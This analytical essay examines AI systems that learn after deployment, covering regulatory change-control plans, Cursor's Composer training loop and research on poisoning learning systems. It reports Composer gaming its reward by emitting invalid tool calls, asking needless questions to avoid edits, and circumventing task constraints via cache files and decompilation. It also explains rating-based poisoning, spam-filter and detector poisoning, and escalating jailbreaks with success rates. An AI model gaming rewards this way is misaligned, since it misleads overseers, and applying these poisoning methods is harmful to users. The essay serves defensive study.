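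An assessor would ask whether the vendor has pre-determined any changes, and whether the instructions for customers cover how performance will change and how to use the system during and after an update. The assessor would also ask whether the system learns after deployment and what it learns from, such as its own outputs, human feedback or decisions. The retailer's system would learn from decisions that recruiters made after seeing its rankings, so their agreement with the rankings is hard to interpret. A recruiter who accepts the top ten names may think they are the best candidates, or may not have read the rest.

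The assessor would then ask how the vendor keeps poor outputs from feeding later learning, how it judges whether its countermeasures work, and what it will do if they fail. The assessor would also ask about poisoning, including tampering by authorised or unauthorised staff, how the vendor spots unusual patterns in incoming data, and whether it reassesses security risks after retraining. Checking incoming data is especially important in recruitment, because every applicant supplies some of the material the system may learn from.

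The questionnaire sets few numerical standards. Providers choose and justify their own thresholds, so two providers could answer every question and accept very different risks. Punzi and colleagues also built it around a system that uses another company's model without further training, and they leave empirical evaluation to future work. Its questions about continued learning are sensible, but there is no evidence yet that answering them would reveal a bad plan.

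The paper also identifies a practical obstacle to replacing the underlying model. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose more detail to regulators than to the companies that build on those models. A recruitment vendor may therefore not learn how the new model's training differed from the old one's, and would have to rely on its own tests or negotiate a contract that entitles it to more information.

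### Change control plans for medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews such plans itself. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application to sell a medical device. If the FDA authorises the device with the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission. Congress wrote this power into law in 2022. The FDA issued final guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

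Under the guidance, the manufacturer should provide three documents. A description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. A modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result against pass marks set in advance, and deliver the update. An impact assessment compares the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others, and explains how the protocol controls the risks. If a new version misses its pass marks, the manufacturer should not release it.

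The manufacturer must also state whether an update will be the same everywhere or differ between sites. Suppose a hospital replaces its X-ray machine, and an AI system reads the new images less accurately because they look different. The manufacturer might restore the system's accuracy by retraining it for that hospital alone. But the hospital may have few cases of a rare disease on which to test the new version, and the manufacturer would have to keep track of different versions at different sites. An update that is the same everywhere is easier to test because the manufacturer can pool data across sites, but an improvement in average accuracy can hide a decline at one hospital.

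Updates can also be manual, where a person reviews or approves some step, or automatic, where software applies the change itself. A device with automatic, site-specific updates comes closest to learning continuously in the field and is the hardest to check. When the FDA first proposed change control plans in 2019, it noted that the AI devices it had authorised were typically locked. The guidance now allows manufacturers to propose automatic updates, but this does not show that any authorised device already learns continuously in use.

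The FDA advises manufacturers seeking advance approval to include in their plans only a limited number of specific changes that they can test. A plan to retrain a tumour detector on images from a new brand of scanner would fit, but a plan to let the detector change in any way based on doctors' feedback would be very difficult to justify.

### The trouble with broad plans

The FDA's caution reflects the main objection to approving changes in advance. A plan narrow enough to examine thoroughly may allow too little learning to be useful, but a broader one may cover versions that nobody has examined. Monthly retraining could produce any of an enormous number of sets of weights, and the assessor sees only the tests that the new weights will have to pass.

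For example, a coding assistant that had learned to recommend the attackers' insecure library could comply with a plan that required only good scores on general coding tests. Under a rule that allowed only frozen models, an assessor could at least have tested that version before its release.

Supporters can reply that assessors of frozen versions also use a limited set of tests and could easily miss the same library. That is true, but a new assessment lets someone ask new questions, for example about an attack that researchers discovered after the earlier tests were written. A plan can recover some of this benefit by requiring the provider to update its tests and let outsiders examine the current version at set intervals. CERRE suggests a similar periodic check on whether many small updates have added up to a substantial modification, though it warns of the extra cost.

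A provider can also restrict what the system can learn, which is better than accepting any change that passes the tests. It might train only an adapter, use feedback only from verified customers, and limit the learning to one task. Even then, a planned change can disrupt other systems that rely on the updated system's output, as in CERRE's example of a hospital.

The law also limits approval to what the provider assessed. On CERRE's reading of the Act, changes in performance must stay within the limits of the initial risk assessment, so a provider could not defend a dangerous new behaviour by saying that its plan mentioned retraining. This helps establish who is responsible for the behaviour after someone has found it, but doesn't help anyone detect it.

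A new assessment is also not always as expensive as supporters of advance approval fear. EU product guidance lets a company skip tests on aspects of a product that a modification has not affected. This works well for a machine with a new motor, but it helps less with a retrained neural network, because the provider may need to run the tests to find out which behaviours have changed.

The case for approval in advance is therefore most convincing for a system with one well-defined job, whose serious errors are known and can be measured before release. A tumour detector fits this description well. A recruitment system fits less well, because the employer rarely learns how rejected applicants would have performed. A general-purpose assistant hardly fits, because users can ask for almost anything and any fixed set of tests covers only a small part of what it does.

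The EU's mechanism mostly doesn't cover such assistants. CERRE points out that general-purpose systems usually have no initial conformity assessment, so there is no approved baseline for judging a change. An ordinary coding assistant is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. If its provider updates it every five hours, its users depend on whatever checks the provider chooses to run on each update.

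## The case for continuous learning with a check on every update

Supporters of continuous learning think such checks can be good enough. In their view, real use supplies information that no simulation has, and a provider that updates its model several times a day can also fix the model's faults within a day.

Cursor's coding model, Composer, is a good test of this view because in March 2026 the company described how its training loop works, what it gained and two things that went wrong.

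### What simulations leave out

Developers usually train a coding model in simulation. They give it a copy of a codebase and a task, then score the result, for example by running tests on the code. Jackson and colleagues write that this works well for coding because developers can reproduce a programmer's computer quite faithfully. It is much harder to simulate the programmer who uses the model. Developers can have another model play that role, but the coding model then learns to satisfy an imperfect imitation of a user.

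Programmers also tend to write shorter requests than people who write benchmarks do. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) compares public benchmarks with CursorBench, a set of tasks from the company's own coding sessions. The median CursorBench request is 390 characters long, against 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks. A model trained on long, precise instructions gets little practice at interpreting short, vague ones.

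Simulation can also distort a model's behaviour. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes detect that its environment is fake, and then tries tricks that raise its score there. He gave no figures for how often this happens. Training on real sessions largely avoids the problem, because the model learns in the setting where people use it.

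Continuous learning can also correct problems quickly. If a new version of a coding assistant starts deleting comments from the files it edits, users' complaints from Monday morning go into the next update, and the assistant may delete fewer comments by Monday evening.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

In about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from programmers' sessions, turns their reactions into scores, and adjusts all the model's weights. It then runs the new checkpoint through its test suites, including CursorBench, and deploys it if there are no significant regressions.

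Cursor keeps its training cycle short because feedback on an old checkpoint is a poor guide to improving a new one. Suppose checkpoint B has already learned to read dates day-first from British users' complaints about checkpoint A. Training B on the same complaints would push it further towards day-first dates, perhaps even in files that are obviously American. The log contains no reactions to B's own mistakes, so it has no feedback that would correct this. Data is "on-policy" when it comes from the model being trained, and a short cycle keeps Composer's data on-policy or nearly so.

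The feedback is also noisy, which makes a short cycle difficult. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which runs part of Composer's training infrastructure, explained in the same interview that a simulation can give a model 16 or 128 attempts at one task and compare them. A real programmer sees only one attempt, and if she is unhappy with it, the company can't easily tell whether the model did badly or the task was unusually hard, so it has to average over many sessions.

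Only a heavily used product can collect that much data quickly. Tab, the Cursor model that predicts a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson and colleagues put its cycle at 1.5 to 2 hours, during which it receives roughly 25 to 33 million requests. If collecting data takes up most of Composer's five hours, a product with a thousandth of the traffic would need about seven months to collect as much, so continuous learning of this kind would hardly be faster than ordinary releases.

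Composer's cycle may also get longer. Programmers now usually react within an hour of a suggested edit, but Cursor expects its agents to work alone for several hours. Users would then judge finished work, and their feedback would be clearer than a reaction to one edit but would arrive later. Cassano expects to lengthen the cycle for this reason, which would slow repairs that depend on user feedback.

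### How much the loop improved the models

Cursor's new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Assuming people used Tab as much as before, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the main benefit was fewer interruptions. For example, if the old model made 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 300, the new one would make 790 and they would accept about 303. Rejected suggestions would fall from 700 to about 487.

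A provider could get some of this benefit without changing the main model. In 2022 the programmer Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot used a small separate model to score each suggestion using 11 features, such as the programming language, and hid any that scored below 15%. Cursor preferred to train Tab itself because Tab already had a much richer representation of the code. A separate filter is easier to inspect and replace, but it can only hide bad suggestions.

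For Composer 1.5, Cursor ran an A/B test, giving different users different versions and comparing the results. With the updated version, edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13% less often, and the delay in responding fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users or the margins of error, or say whether these are relative changes. With Cursor's traffic, even differences this small could easily be larger than chance would produce. The differences are still modest, and the first two measures probably resemble the signals Composer was trained on, which makes them weaker evidence of better code than an independent measure would be.

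Most of Composer's ability comes from sources other than live use. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, up from 44.2% for Composer 1.5, after further training on code and reinforcement learning in simulated sessions. That gain is not directly comparable with the A/B results, but the people who built the system also describe learning from live use as a smaller contribution. Dzhulgakov called it "the cherry on top". Cassano said that a model has to be good before it can learn this way, because people won't use a bad one and so won't give it feedback. On this evidence, a company that gave up continuous learning would lose some refinement but keep most of its model's ability.

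### How Composer gamed its score

Reward hacking means scoring well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. A model that learns from live use has many opportunities for it, because a mistake anywhere between the user's reaction and the final score can reward bad behaviour.

One such mistake involved tool calls, the instructions that Composer writes to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer then began to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor had never rewarded these calls, but it penalised other failed attempts, which made those attempts less likely and invalid calls relatively more likely. Jackson and colleagues call this deliberate, though the mechanism doesn't require any intention. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the invalid calls in the data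 and scoring them as failures.

Clarifying questions caused a subtler problem, because a good assistant should sometimes ask them. Part of Composer's score depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid losing points for bad code by asking a question instead of writing any. Cursor hasn't published the formula, but the simplified rule for Tab shows the incentive. Under that rule, an edit with a 10% chance of acceptance scores −0.15 on average, while making no edit scores zero. This is reasonable for Tab, since nobody asked for the suggestion, but a programmer who asks Composer for an edit may well want it to try. Because of a quirk in the scoring, the incentive to ask never reversed, and Composer made fewer and fewer edits. Cursor noticed the decline through its monitoring and changed the scoring to stop it.

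Avoiding risky edits can also make a model look better in an A/B test. Suppose programmers request 80 easy edits and 20 risky ones, and would keep 90% of the easy ones and half of the risky ones. If the model attempts all 100, they keep 82. If it responds to the risky requests with questions instead, they keep 72 of 80. The share kept rises from 82% to 90%, but programmers end up with ten fewer useful edits. There is no sign that this explains Composer 1.5's improvement, but the possibility is a reason to report the number of edits alongside the share that users keep.

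### Would users notice?

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk when a model learns from live use, but argue that it is harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but with real users each attempt "essentially becomes a bug report", because they complain when the code doesn't work.

This is plausible for faults that programmers notice quickly, such as code that crashes or an assistant that keeps asking needless questions. However, Cursor's two cases are weak evidence for it. The company found the needless questions by watching the editing rate, and Jackson and colleagues don't explain how it found the broken tool calls. Users were already reacting to Composer while both problems developed, but their reactions didn't prevent either one.

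The argument is much weaker for faults that users don't see. Suppose Composer can write either a secure login page that checks everything a visitor types, or a shorter, insecure one that works just as well in a demonstration but lets an attacker read the database. If programmers accept the insecure version 62% of the time and the secure one 60%, their average scores under Tab's simplified rule are 0.37 and 0.35, so training favours the insecure code. Checking whether the edit stays in the codebase won't help much, because the insecure code may stay there until somebody attacks the site.

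Some training signals are even more short-term. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source code-completion system that learns from users much as Tab does. The system counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer doesn't accept it within 10 seconds or makes another edit first. This is a reasonable measure of convenience, but 10 seconds is rarely long enough to judge whether a suggestion is safe.

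Users may also like a fault in a model, as OpenAI found in 2025 when an update that had done well with users in testing made GPT-4o excessively flattering.

Tests before release could catch some of what users miss. Besides CursorBench, the *Composer 2 Technical Report* lists test suites for handling ambiguous requests, following instructions, leaving code alone when the user only asked a question, code quality, and coping with interruptions. The code-quality suite might catch some insecure code, but none is specifically for security. In *Bots for the last mile* (September 2026), Lalkaka announced two relevant Cursor tools: a bot that finds and fixes security issues in customers' code and another that watches changes after they go live. Running a security bot on samples of code written by each checkpoint would be an obvious addition to the five-hour check. Using its findings as a training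 signal would be riskier, since Composer might learn to write insecure code that the bot doesn't recognise.

Cursor already relies on more than complaints to find cheating. During Composer 2's simulated training, its engineers noticed that the model had begun to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, or to use only the terminal, and they adjusted the rewards when necessary. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes more elaborate cases. In one, the model had to work without a function that had been removed, but it reconstructed the function's signature from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct another company's programming interface. Automated monitoring tools helped Cursor find both. These cases suggest that a provider needs to look for cheating rather than wait for complaints, though they don't refute the claim about bug reports,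 because the simulated tasks involved no users.

### What NIST's proof establishes

In June 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, announced a mathematical proof that it said supports a "continuous-monitor-and-update" approach to AI security. According to the agency, no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the filters, rules and training that keep a system from producing forbidden material, and an adversarial prompt is an input written to get past them. If NIST is right, a system that passes its tests once and never changes will always have weaknesses for attackers to find.

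*Robust AI Security and Alignment*, by the NIST scientist Vassilev (2025), sets out the proof, which adapts the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The proof concerns statements of the form "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than *n* bits". A short program can output one word a million times, but a prompt that looks random may need a program about as long as itself. A policy can block infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt by adding harmless words. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement must be true of some blocked prompts.

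Suppose a checking program could verify one of these statements for a very large *n*. A search program could then go through every blocked prompt and every possible proof, and print the first prompt for which the checker confirms the statement. The search program needs only a fixed amount of code and the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits, or 20 bits if *n* is a million. It would therefore be much shorter than *n* bits, yet it would print a prompt that, by the confirmed statement, no program that short can print. This contradiction means the checker can never confirm such a statement, even when it is true.

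The argument shows that there is a limit to what a checking program can verify, but not that every AI system can be broken. The statements the checker can't verify are about the length of the shortest program that prints a given prompt, which has nothing to do with whether the prompt is harmful. The policy also already blocks every prompt in the argument. The theorem would apply even to a chatbot that refused all inputs, which could never be tricked into giving a forbidden answer. NIST's stronger conclusion, that some prompt will always get through, therefore needs a further argument.

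Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which limit prompt length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a complete list of the harmful ones could exist in principle, but in practice nobody could compile it or test every prompt. This practical limit and the record of real attacks are both better reasons to keep looking for weaknesses than the theorem is. Vassilev cites a large public competition in which prompt-based attacks on AI agents had a near-perfect success rate.

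The agency's practical advice is sensible even without the theorem. It recommends that organisations employ red teams (people who try to break a system before attackers do), keep updating guardrails against the prompts those teams find, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding new attacks too expensive to be worthwhile.

None of this requires a system to learn from its users. A provider could freeze the model, pay a red team to attack it, and add a rule to the filter whenever an attack worked. Vassilev counts a model's alignment training as a guardrail, so an update might also change the weights, but the defenders would choose the training examples. The advice is a reason not to require a lengthy new assessment before a provider can change even a filter. It supports rapid repair, which is half of the case for continuous learning,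 but doesn't settle whether ordinary users should supply the training data.

### Whose feedback Composer learns from

Users who supply training data can also supply bad data. Jackson and colleagues warn that the model can exploit any weak point in the system, from data collection to scoring, but they don't discuss users who might do the same. They also don't mention any defence against dishonest feedback, such as a limit on how much one user can influence an update.

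Cassano said in the Sequoia interview that Cursor looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" with an output, but Cursor would not describe its reward signal in more detail. Keeping the signal secret makes it harder to manipulate, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how easily someone could manipulate it.

Composer also learns from only some of its users. Cursor never trains on a customer's code when Privacy Mode is on, which is the default for Enterprise teams. When it is off, the company may train on code, prompts and editor actions, according to the terms quoted in ConductAtlas' *Cursor Data Use & Privacy Overview* (2026). More than half of all users have Privacy Mode enabled, according to a company statement quoted in a post on Cursor's forum, *Grok-Code-Fast-1 Data Retention/Training Policy (Free Period)*.

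This weakens the argument that users will expose faults, because large companies with security teams are probably underrepresented in the feedback. It also makes manipulation easier. If half of all users opt out, the same number of hostile accounts makes up twice the share of those who remain. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations. These could confine the effect of bad feedback to one customer, but a few employees might then supply much of the training signal.

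Cursor's later publications don't settle the matter. *Introducing Composer 2.5* discusses cheating by the model but not hostile feedback. SpaceX has since bought the company, and Cursor now also promotes a newer model, Grok 4.6, so it is unclear whether the five-hour loop is still running. Cursor may well have defences it keeps private, as many companies do. But its public results come from a loop in which most users presumably wanted good code, and those results don't show how many dishonest users it would take to change what Composer writes.

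## Can outsiders steer a system through ordinary feedback?

Spam filters learned from new email long before chatbots collected ratings, so some early experiments on this question tested spam filters. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes scores each word by how often it appears in spam and in legitimate email, then judges a new message by combining the scores of its most informative words. An organisation might retrain the filter every week on the email its staff had received, so anyone who could email them could add to the training data.

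The simplest attack was to send emails containing an entire English dictionary. The recipients correctly treat these as spam, and at the next retraining the filter counts every word in them as appearing in spam. Suppose the filter has learned from 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate emails, and "scaffolding" appears in ten of the legitimate ones and in no spam. Apart from a small correction for rare words, the word's spam score is its rate in spam divided by the sum of its rates in spam and legitimate email, so it starts at zero. After 100 dictionary emails, the word has appeared in about 2% of spam and 0.2% of legitimate email, and its score rises to about 0.91. The score of a common word that had appeared in 40% of spam and 80% of legitimate email would rise only from 0.33 to 0.34.

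Rare words were enough to break the spam filter. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) explains that any particular rare word is unlikely to appear in the next email, but several of them probably will. In tests on a research collection of real emails, 101 attack emails in a training set of about 10,000 made the filter so inaccurate that most users would have gained nothing from keeping it. The 1% share understates the size of the attack because each attack email was enormous. At a 2% share, the attack emails contained about seven times as many words as all the original email combined.

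Nelson and colleagues also tested an attack meant to block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sends spam containing words that the bid is likely to include. When the researchers added 100 of these emails to a mailbox of 5,000, and the attacker had guessed half the target's words correctly, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. A defence that discarded any message that made the filter less accurate caught every dictionary email but could not identify the targeted ones, because the email they were meant to block had not arrived yet.

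The attackers in these experiments never gave a false label. Huang and colleagues thought people were unlikely to deliberately mislabel messages in a filter that served only themselves or a small organisation, but warned that many users of web-based email might be malicious. Chatbot ratings have the same weakness, because they also come from users who might be malicious.

### Poisoning a detector slowly

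An attacker can also spread the bad data over several rounds of training. *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studies a detector that monitors a large computer network for unusual surges in traffic. The detector uses principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns responsible for most of the variation in the data. It treats traffic that fits those patterns as normal and raises an alarm when too much of the traffic doesn't fit. Every week it relearns the patterns from the previous week's traffic, leaving out anything it flagged.

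Someone who plans to flood a victim with traffic can prepare by sending extra traffic along the same route, mostly at times when the route is already busy. This makes traffic on the route more variable, so a detector trained on that week's data is more likely to treat surges there as normal. Using data from Abilene, a US research network, Rubinstein and colleagues found that one week of extra traffic, averaging 10% on the affected links, raised the share of simulated floods that escaped detection from 3.67% to 28%.

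The attack worked better when it was gradual. When the attacker started small and increased the traffic on the affected links by 5% a week, half of the floods escaped detection after three weeks. To do as well in a single week, the attacker would have had to raise traffic by about 18%, which is easier to notice. The detector rejected only about 5% of the extra traffic each week during the gradual attack, because it was comparing new traffic with a week that the attacker had already influenced.

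Rubinstein and colleagues ran the gradual attack on synthetic traffic because the real network changed so much from week to week that the detector was unreliable even without an attacker. The exact figures may therefore not carry over to real networks. A gradual attack would also be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes that large.

A provider that compares each checkpoint only with the one before it can likewise miss a large change that builds up in small steps. Ten successive increases of 5% compound to 63%, but each comparison shows only 5%. Comparing every checkpoint with the original release as well would reveal the total.

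ANTIDOTE is also the name of the replacement detector that Rubinstein and colleagues designed. The original finds patterns with the greatest variance, which a few extreme values can inflate. The replacement measures spread by the median distance from the median. For the values 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, that distance is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1.6. If an attacker changes the 12 to 100, the standard deviation rises to about 40, while the median distance stays at 1. The replacement's alarm threshold is also less sensitive to extreme values. Rubinstein and colleagues report that poisoning had little effect on the replacement, and that it performed about as well as the original when there was no attack.

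This defence suits measurements such as traffic volumes, where poisoned values tend to be extreme. It is harder to apply to ratings because an attacker's thumbs-up looks like anyone else's.

### What is known about Tay

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the best-known public case of users corrupting a system, but there is little evidence that Tay learned from them. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016, promising that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" (Fortune, 2016). Users soon got it to post racist messages. Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

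The chatbot Tay repeated whatever a user typed after the words "repeat after me". A press report preserved in the AI Incident Database found that many of its worst tweets were copies made this way, although Tay also wrote some strange ones unprompted. A chatbot with the same function would have posted the copies even if it did not learn after deployment.

PromptRiskDB reproduces a case study from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. According to the case study, Tay learned from users who skewed its data with abusive language, and then repeated such language unprompted to innocent people. Microsoft did not confirm this at the time. It apologised and described a coordinated attack on a vulnerability, but did not explain how the attack worked. PCWorld reported only that "many believe" Tay learned the phrases it repeated.

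Microsoft had trained Tay on public data before its release, according to another report in the AI Incident Database, and some of the offensive language in the unprompted tweets could have come from that data. The tweets therefore don't settle whether users' feedback changed the model. Tay is good evidence that strangers will organise to misuse a public chatbot within hours, but finding out how much bad feedback it takes to change a model requires a controlled experiment.

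### Teaching a model with ratings alone

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM Hypnosis*, using an attacker with the same access as any customer of a chatbot. The attacker could write prompts and rate the answers, but could not write the answers, add other text to the training data or see inside the model.

Suppose the attacker wants the model to claim that an invented animal exists. If the model makes that claim only once in 10,000 answers, the attacker will almost never get a false answer to approve. Hillel and colleagues therefore used prompts that made the model about equally likely to give the true answer or the false one. The attacker approved the false answers and disapproved the true ones.

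A simplified calculation shows why the attack works best when the model is equally likely to give the true or the false answer. Suppose only these two answers are possible, and the model gives the false one with probability *p*. The attacker can then approve a false answer in a fraction *p* of attempts. Each approval pushes the model towards that answer by an amount proportional to 1 − *p*, because a model that is almost certain to give an answer has little room to become more certain. The average push per attempt is therefore proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is one half but only about 0.01 when *p* is 1% or 99%. Disapproving the true answers adds the same average push again.

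The attacker also needs the effect to spread beyond these artificial conversations, since ordinary users will ask about the animal in their own way. Some spread is likely because the same weights produce the answers in both settings. Hillel and colleagues found that the spread was stronger when the attacker's prompts also included the question ordinary users would later ask.

Hillel and colleagues tested this mainly on Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with about seven billion weights, and checked the results on another model of similar size. In the standard test, they trained the model on 2,000 ratings, 200 from the attacker and the rest from a public collection of ordinary preferences. The training method, KTO, uses separate approvals and disapprovals. They then tested the model without the attacker's prompts, either making it choose between a true and a false statement or asking it an open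 question.

| What the attacker promoted | Attacker's ratings | Test | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims about an invented animal or other entity | 200 of 2,000 | Choice of two | 5% | 51%, or 65% with the question included |
| False financial news | 200 of 2,000 | Choice of two | 34% | 80.7% |
| False financial news | 100, plus 10,000 clean | Choice of two | 34% | 73% |
| Insecure code | 200 of 2,000 | Open question | Not given | 60% |
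| Invented facts | 5,000 of 10,000 | Open question | Not given | 16% |

The rise for invented entities, from 5% to 51%, was smaller but still large. The model had almost always rejected the false statement, and now it chose it about as often as it would by guessing. The starting rate for financial news was high because small models often get vague questions about markets wrong.

The insecure code switched off the check that confirms a website is genuine, which lets an eavesdropper read or alter the data sent to it. The code still runs, so a programmer might not notice. This result is the most worrying in practice, because people usually ask an assistant to write code rather than to choose between two versions. However, Hillel and colleagues don't give the unpoisoned model's rate alongside the 60%, so it is unclear how much of that figure the attack caused.

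The attack left few signs elsewhere. Scores on a short general-knowledge exam stayed roughly the same, so general tests would probably have missed it.

### Where the attack was weak

Invented facts rarely appeared when the model answered freely. Hillel and colleagues tried training sets of 1,000 to 5,000 ratings, with the attacker supplying 10% to 40% of them. In open answers, the model went back to what it had learned before, for both the invented entities and the false financial news. They got the 16% in the table only after giving the attacker half of 10,000 ratings, a share no real attacker could easily reach on a popular product.

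The training method can teach a model a false fact thoroughly. When Hillel and colleagues put false answers and approvals directly into the training data, instead of coaxing the answers from the model, the model chose the false claim in 97% of two-choice tests and repeated it in 93% of open answers. Much of the protection in the realistic case therefore came from the attacker's lack of control over what the model wrote. A provider that trains on answers that users have edited gives attackers some of that control.

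The researchers suggest that strengthening something a model already does is easier than introducing a new idea. The model had been exposed to plenty of insecure code before the attack and only had to produce it more often, but the invented animal was entirely new to it. If they are right, ratings are better suited to changing which of two familiar libraries a coding assistant recommends than to making it treat a nonexistent library as real.

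The effect was also much smaller under a second training method, DPO, which learns from pairs of answers rather than separate ratings. Hillel and colleagues report 11% for two-way choices and 5% for open answers. It is unclear from their wording whether the 11% is the final rate or the increase, but either would be far below the 51% and 65% under KTO. They still call the two methods comparable and conclude that the weakness is not specific to one of them. A fairer conclusion is that poisoned feedback had some effect under both methods, and that the choice of method may matter a great deal.

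The researchers tried their prompts on GPT-5, which gave the attacker's answer 43% of the time, but they did not train GPT-5 on the resulting ratings or attack any commercial product. The test suggests a stronger model will still produce false answers for an attacker to approve. It doesn't show that approving them would change the model. A company may filter its feedback, combine it with other training that counteracts the attack, or limit how much each account contributes.

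### Why honest users may not dilute the poison

In the financial-news test, a large number of honest ratings mostly failed to outweigh a few dishonest ones. Between the two versions of the test, the attacker's share fell from 10% to 1% and the number of poisoned ratings halved, but the rate of false choices fell only from 80.7% to 73%.

Hillel and colleagues suspect this is because the poisoned ratings all push the model in the same direction, while most honest ratings are about other subjects. For example, a thousand approvals of good recipes don't contradict a false claim about the stock market.

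Poisoned ratings can also keep most of their influence when honest ratings are added, because some training programs adjust the model more times when they have more data. Suppose a program processes ratings in batches of 100 and, after each batch, adjusts the weights by the average of the changes that the individual ratings would produce. If 100 of 1,000 ratings are poisoned, each of the ten batches contains about ten poisoned ratings, which move the model about a tenth as far as a fully poisoned batch would. Over ten batches, this adds up to the effect of about one fully poisoned batch. If 100 of 10,000 ratings are poisoned, each of the 100 batches contains about one, which moves the model about a hundredth as far as a fully poisoned batch would, and the total effect is about the same.

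Dilution works better if the provider trains on a fixed number of ratings. A random sample of 1,000 ratings from the 10,000 would contain only about ten from the attacker. Honest ratings also help when they concern the same claim, since users who reject it train the model away from it. This makes obscure subjects the easiest targets, because few users would ever correct a claim about, for example, a little-used software library. Rare words were the weak point of SpamBayes for much the same reason.

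Research on pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, points to the same conclusion. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion weights on text that included poisoned documents, which taught the models to produce gibberish whenever they saw a certain phrase. About 250 of these documents were enough at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

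The figure of 250 documents doesn't transfer to ratings. An attacker who poisons pretraining data writes the documents, and the model learns to predict every word in them, whereas an attacker who rates answers can only give one judgement on each whole answer the model produces. Preference tuning also usually penalises a model for moving too far from its earlier version. Souly and colleagues tied the bad behaviour to a phrase that hardly ever appears in clean text, so nothing else in the data contradicted it, while a false claim about a real company has to compete with what the model has already learned.

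On the other hand, feedback arrives late in a model's training, so there may be less training afterwards to weaken the attacker's effect.

The two studies therefore support counting poisoned examples as well as measuring their share, but only within the range they tested. Hillel and colleagues tested no share below about 1%. In one training cycle of Cursor's Tab, 100 poisoned ratings would be three or four in every million. Nobody has published a test of this attack at a share near that low.

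It is also unclear how many people an attack would take, because Hillel and colleagues counted ratings rather than accounts. If a provider doesn't limit ratings per account, one person could submit all 100. If it uses at most five per account in each training round, 100 ratings would take 20 accounts, which is still easy for a determined attacker, and 5,000 would take 1,000 accounts.

### Learning from the conversation itself

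An attacker may not need ratings if a system learns directly from what users type. In *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested chat models that updated an adapter after each user message and discarded it at the end of the session. Each update trained the model to predict the user's words better. This can help a model adjust to an unfamiliar subject, but it also lets the user choose the training data.

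Feng and colleagues prepared 100 sequences of 12 messages, each of which began harmlessly and moved in small steps towards a harmful request. The model learned from the first eleven messages and then answered the last. Gradual escalation can also weaken a frozen model's refusals, so they ran each sequence again without updates. The difference between the two runs measures the effect of the learning.

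The tests covered four open models, all with eight billion weights or fewer, and another model judged whether each final answer gave real help with the harmful request. Updates raised the success rate by an average of 13.00 percentage points when each model gave its single most likely answer. When the attacker could draw ten answers and needed only one to succeed, the average rise was 22.25 points. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went from 15% to 31% on the first measure and from 20% to 51% on the second. With only 100 requests per model, some of the smaller differences could be partly chance, but success rates rose for all four models on both measures.

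Much of the compliance came from the conversation alone. Qwen3-8B complied with 59% of the requests without any updates and 72% with them. To isolate the effect of the updates, Feng and colleagues also gave the model the final request with no conversation before it. It complied 1% of the time with a fresh adapter and 8% with the adapter from the attack. With ten answers to choose from, the rates were 5% and 35%. The updates had therefore changed the model itself, but the change was narrow. An adapter from one attack raised compliance with the other 99 harmful requests to only 2.1%.

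The damage also depended on the training text. In further sessions, the model answered the original messages but trained instead on harmless questions on the same topic, harmful questions on another topic, or unrelated harmless text. Each substitute removed most of the increase. Two other kinds of multi-step attack, which avoided openly harmful wording in the messages used for training, did not consistently benefit from the updates, and in some cases the learning model complied less often than the frozen one. In these tests, updating an adapter during a conversation was therefore dangerous only when the training text was both harmful and close to the final request.

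To affect other users' sessions, attackers would need to influence something those sessions share, such as the model's weights, a memory store or updates combined from many users' devices.

Feng and colleagues tried two safeguards, with opposite results. In the first, a separate model checked each incoming message and ended the session as soon as it classified one as unsafe. This stopped all 100 attacks before the final request, on average at about the sixth or seventh message.

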